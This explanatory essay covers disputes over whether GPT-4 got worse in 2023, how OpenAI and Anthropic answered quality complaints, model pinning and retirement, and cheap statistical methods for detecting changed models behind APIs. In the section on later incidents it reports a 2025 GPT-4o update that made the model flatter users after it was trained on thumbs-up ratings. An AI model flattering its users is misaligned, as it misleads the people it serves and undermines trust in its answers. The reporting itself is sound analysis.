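Fine-tuning can therefore reduce real abilities, although some of the apparent loss is often suppression. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how heavily the company fine-tuned the June snapshot, or with which methods, so these studies cannot establish what happened to GPT-4. The critics' other premise, that capabilities come from pre-training, was a reasonable simplification in 2023 but fits modern models less well. Harmon and colleagues describe the training that follows pre-training as "the dominant driver of capability gains" in these models.

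### What the rebuttal could not show

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that there was "no evidence of capability degradation" in the paper. They were right about the July version, but this does not show that GPT-4 kept all its abilities. To show that an ability survived, someone has to get the June snapshot to use it. The rescoring did this for code, but nobody did it for the prime numbers or for the happy numbers that the authors added after the rebuttal.

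In slides for a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) went further, saying that "slightly different prompts" were needed to elicit the capability. This may well be true, but their July post does not report a prompt that restored the missing steps. "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" overreached in the other direction by saying that GPT-4's "ability to follow user instructions" had decreased, when the study measured only how often GPT-4 followed the particular instructions it was given.

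Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that changed behaviour and lost capability can affect users in very similar ways. They wrote that it is "little comfort" to tell a frustrated user that the capability still exists but now needs a new prompting strategy. The difference matters more when a developer tries to fix the problem, because removing formatting marks or rewording a prompt will not help if the model can no longer do the task.

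## OpenAI's response, and how AI companies answer such complaints now

OpenAI first answered the complaints on 13 July 2023, five days before Chen and colleagues posted their paper. Peter Welinder tweeted a denial, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"*, and added that OpenAI made each new version "smarter than the previous one". He suspected that heavier use explained the complaints, but asked for examples of tasks on which GPT-4 had got worse. One user sent a question that GPT-4 answered correctly only on the second attempt, and Welinder called this a bug.

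Welinder was responding to scattered complaints, many of them about the ChatGPT website. OpenAI's tone had changed by 19 July, when it faced a systematic comparison of two snapshots. Logan Kilpatrick, who led its work with outside developers, thanked the researchers on Twitter and said the team was aware of "the reported regressions" and looking into them. He also wanted such research to come with a public set of tests, so that OpenAI could check new models against known failures. The Decoder's *Study shows evidence of degradation in ChatGPT's performance since March* contrasted Kilpatrick's response with earlier statements from OpenAI staff that nothing had changed.

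OpenAI gave its fullest answer on 20 July, in a note at the top of its June announcement of gpt-4-0613. It did not mention the paper or report any findings from Kilpatrick's colleagues. OpenAI wrote that most of its measures had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", and admitted that its testing "isn't perfect". Developers could avoid such changes by pinning a model version, because OpenAI promised to do nothing that would affect its output. It also extended support for the March snapshots to at least June 2024, citing customer feedback.

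The note left out the details developers most needed. OpenAI named function calling as an improvement, but it gave no scores and did not name any task that had got worse. When Scientific American asked about the paper in August, an OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment.

### Was pinning a good enough answer?

OpenAI had a strong case. An update to a model this complex will almost never improve performance on every task, and the paper reported gains as well as losses. If OpenAI had refused to release any model that did worse at anything, it could have released few, if any, updates. The sensible alternative is to let developers keep using the old version while they test the new one, and OpenAI did so.

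But pinning only lets developers delay a change. It does not show them what will change, which was the point of Willison's (2023) complaint about release notes in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that snapshots expire. When they published their rebuttal on 19 July, the March snapshot was due to expire in less than two months. OpenAI extended its availability the next day, which made the problem much less urgent, although users would still have to switch to another version eventually.

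Pinning also did not help people who used the ChatGPT website, because they could not request a dated snapshot. OpenAI still decides when to remove a model from the site. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March, but kept both available to developers through the API.

### What OpenAI changed later

In November 2023 OpenAI introduced a "seed" setting. If a developer sends the same request with the same seed, the model should return the same answer "most of the time". This makes it easier to tell whether a different answer comes from a change in the model or from random variation, which Chen and colleagues had mostly not measured. OpenAI also promised to provide log probabilities, which show how likely each word in an answer was according to the model. It dropped a plan to automatically move the gpt-3.5-turbo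 alias to a new version that December.

OpenAI's release notes improved more slowly. Willison complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that OpenAI had announced a March 2025 update to GPT-4o with a single tweet. He also warned developers against using the alias chatgpt-4o-latest because it tended to change without notice. OpenAI now keeps a dated changelog for developers and a separate page of release notes for its models.

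OpenAI still changes the models behind some aliases. It introduced one, chat-latest, in May 2026, which points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records updates to it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. The October entry does not describe how the model's answers changed. But OpenAI warns that it will keep updating the alias and recommends other models for finished products. This is much clearer than in 2023, when it called its aliases "stable".

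OpenAI also promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. It gives at least three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. But on 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. Neither looks like a preview or a specialised variant, so OpenAI appears to have broken its rule, unless it classifies them differently or had a safety reason that it did not give.

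OpenAI gave six months' notice before retiring each of the GPT-4 snapshots in the study. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0314, just over three years after its release. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of gpt-4-0613 and the gpt-4 alias for 23 October 2026. By November neither was on its list of models awaiting shutdown, so the company almost certainly kept to that date. It sometimes sells dedicated access to a model after shutdown, but customers without it can no longer query either snapshot.

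Some developers were unhappy. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one wrote that many people had spent "disproportionate amounts of time" adapting these older models to their needs. For others, the end of a snapshot meant that the model changed behind the same name, which pinning was meant to prevent. Make, a service for automating office tasks, told its customers in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that it would send requests for gpt-4-0314 to GPT-4.1 from then on, though their existing workflows might still show the old name.

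### What companies found when they investigated later complaints

OpenAI said little in 2023 about what had changed in GPT-4 or why. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published detailed accounts after similar complaints. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is about an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. In September 2025, Anthropic reported on faults in the servers that run Claude, and in April 2026 it reported on problems with Claude Code, its programming tool.

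| Problem | What had changed | Started | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | The model, through retraining | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April 2025 |
| Some Claude requests went to the wrong servers | Serving | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 |
| Some Claude output was corrupted | Serving | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 |
| Claude chose worse words than it should have | Serving | Late August 2025 | Early September 2025 |
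| Claude Code reasoned less by default | A product setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Claude Code lost track of its reasoning | Product software | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| Claude Code kept its text too short | The system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |

**Retraining.** OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, such as correctness and safety. For the April 2025 update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

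OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday its staff could see something was wrong. They had missed the problem because they had no test for flattery, their other tests looked good, and the users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers had said it felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI promised to test for flattery, to block releases over problems with behaviour, and to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. It also admitted that its release notes had not explained enough, a complaint Willison had made almost two years earlier. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage.

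Users in OpenAI's trial preferred a model that the company soon had to withdraw. Blind votes such as Chatbot Arena's also measure what people like at the time, which is a reason to be cautious about them.

The computers that run a model can start to produce errors even when the model's parameters stay the same. Anthropic once seemed to rule this out. Responding to complaints about Claude 3 in 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment that Willison reproduced.

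Three faults made Claude perform worse in August 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, each of which needs its own adjustments. The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted the output. The third, an error in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips, interfered with how Claude chose its next word.

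Anthropic opened an investigation in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It said detailed user reports helped it find the causes. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different chips, so the complaints did not point to any single problem. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, tests in more places and better tools for investigating user reports.

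Pinning does not protect against this kind of fault, because it fixes only which model answers a request, and the provider can still run that model badly by accident. OpenAI's promise that pinned models would not change covered its own decisions but could not rule out mistakes. In September 2026, for example, faulty image encoding made two new models worse at understanding pictures, according to OpenAI's changelog. OpenAI fixed the fault three days after releasing the models and advised developers to repeat any tests that used images.

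**Changes to the product around the model.** Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the 2026 complaints to three changes in its software, none of which affected the API:

- In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program seem frozen. It explained this in the program at the time, but later called it "the wrong tradeoff".
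- A feature to save money and time was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, after a user had been away for an hour. Because of a bug it deleted the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude kept working but forgot why it had made its earlier choices.
- In April, an instruction told Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in its final response. On one test this lowered scores by 3%.

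Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from normal variation in feedback. Its tests did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated changes also hid the deletion bug from staff, and the tests of the new instruction were too narrow to reveal its effect. Anthropic promised to have more of its employees use the public version, test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly, and introduce risky changes gradually.

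Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies. After Anthropic published its findings, Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" even though the models themselves were not to blame.

Both times, Anthropic said that it never makes its models worse on purpose. That statement, like Welinder's denial in 2023, can be true even if users are right that the service got worse. Most people in the 2023 dispute assumed either that OpenAI had changed the model or that nothing had changed. A serving fault or a change to the website could also explain the complaints of May 2023, though there is no evidence that either happened.

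### How outsiders can detect a changed model

Customers learned the causes of these problems only because the companies chose to publish them. Chen and colleagues had urged anyone who depends on a model to keep testing it, but that can be expensive. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that one project that regularly ran standard tests on five models stopped after 40 days because of the cost. They developed a much cheaper method that needs only the first word of each response.

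It uses the way a model chooses its words. The model gives every possible next word a score, and the temperature setting determines how strongly it favours the highest-scoring one. (Models work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) If only two words are possible, the probability of the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)), where g is the gap between their scores and T is the temperature. With a gap of 0.01, the model picks that word 50.2% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.995% of the time at a temperature of 0.001.

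At very low temperatures, most prompts produce the same first word every time, and a small change to the model makes no visible difference. But if a prompt leaves two words tied for the highest score, the model alternates between them, and even a tiny change can break the tie. Chauvin and colleagues call such prompts "border inputs". Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but they are common enough in practice, probably because computers round the scores and don't run a model in exactly the same way every time.

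The method has four steps:

1. Send the model many very short prompts, three times each, at temperature 0, and keep those that produce more than one first word.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each and record how often each word appears.
3. At each later check, send the five prompts three more times.
4. Add up the differences between the old and new shares for each prompt, halve the total, and average the results over the five prompts.

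If a prompt used to produce two words equally often and now always produces one of them, its result is 0.5. A single prompt is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model would give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time. If the prompts are independent, all five would do this by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

The researchers first tried the method on nine small open models that they had deliberately altered. They measured how well it ranked changed models above unchanged ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.9 with hourly checks that would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best alternative that also used only the model's output scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The new method scored 0.87 even when the models had been changed by a single step of fine-tuning.

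Daily checks of 53 commercial services over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public records confirmed that it had redirected the name of one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The changes in the other seven services are less certain. Most of the services were cheap, so the results do not show how often the leading companies change their models.

The method can't show whether a model has got better or worse, or whether the change was in the model or in the computers running it. It also works only if someone started collecting responses before the change. In a separate search of 131 services, the researchers found suitable prompts for 78%. The method failed on two services because they hid the model's reasoning, which included the first word it produced.

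*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), an earlier paper by four of the same researchers, describes an even more sensitive method that compares log probabilities. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a site that gives access to hundreds of models, provided log probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't provide them or let developers set the temperature, so neither published method would work on it without changes.
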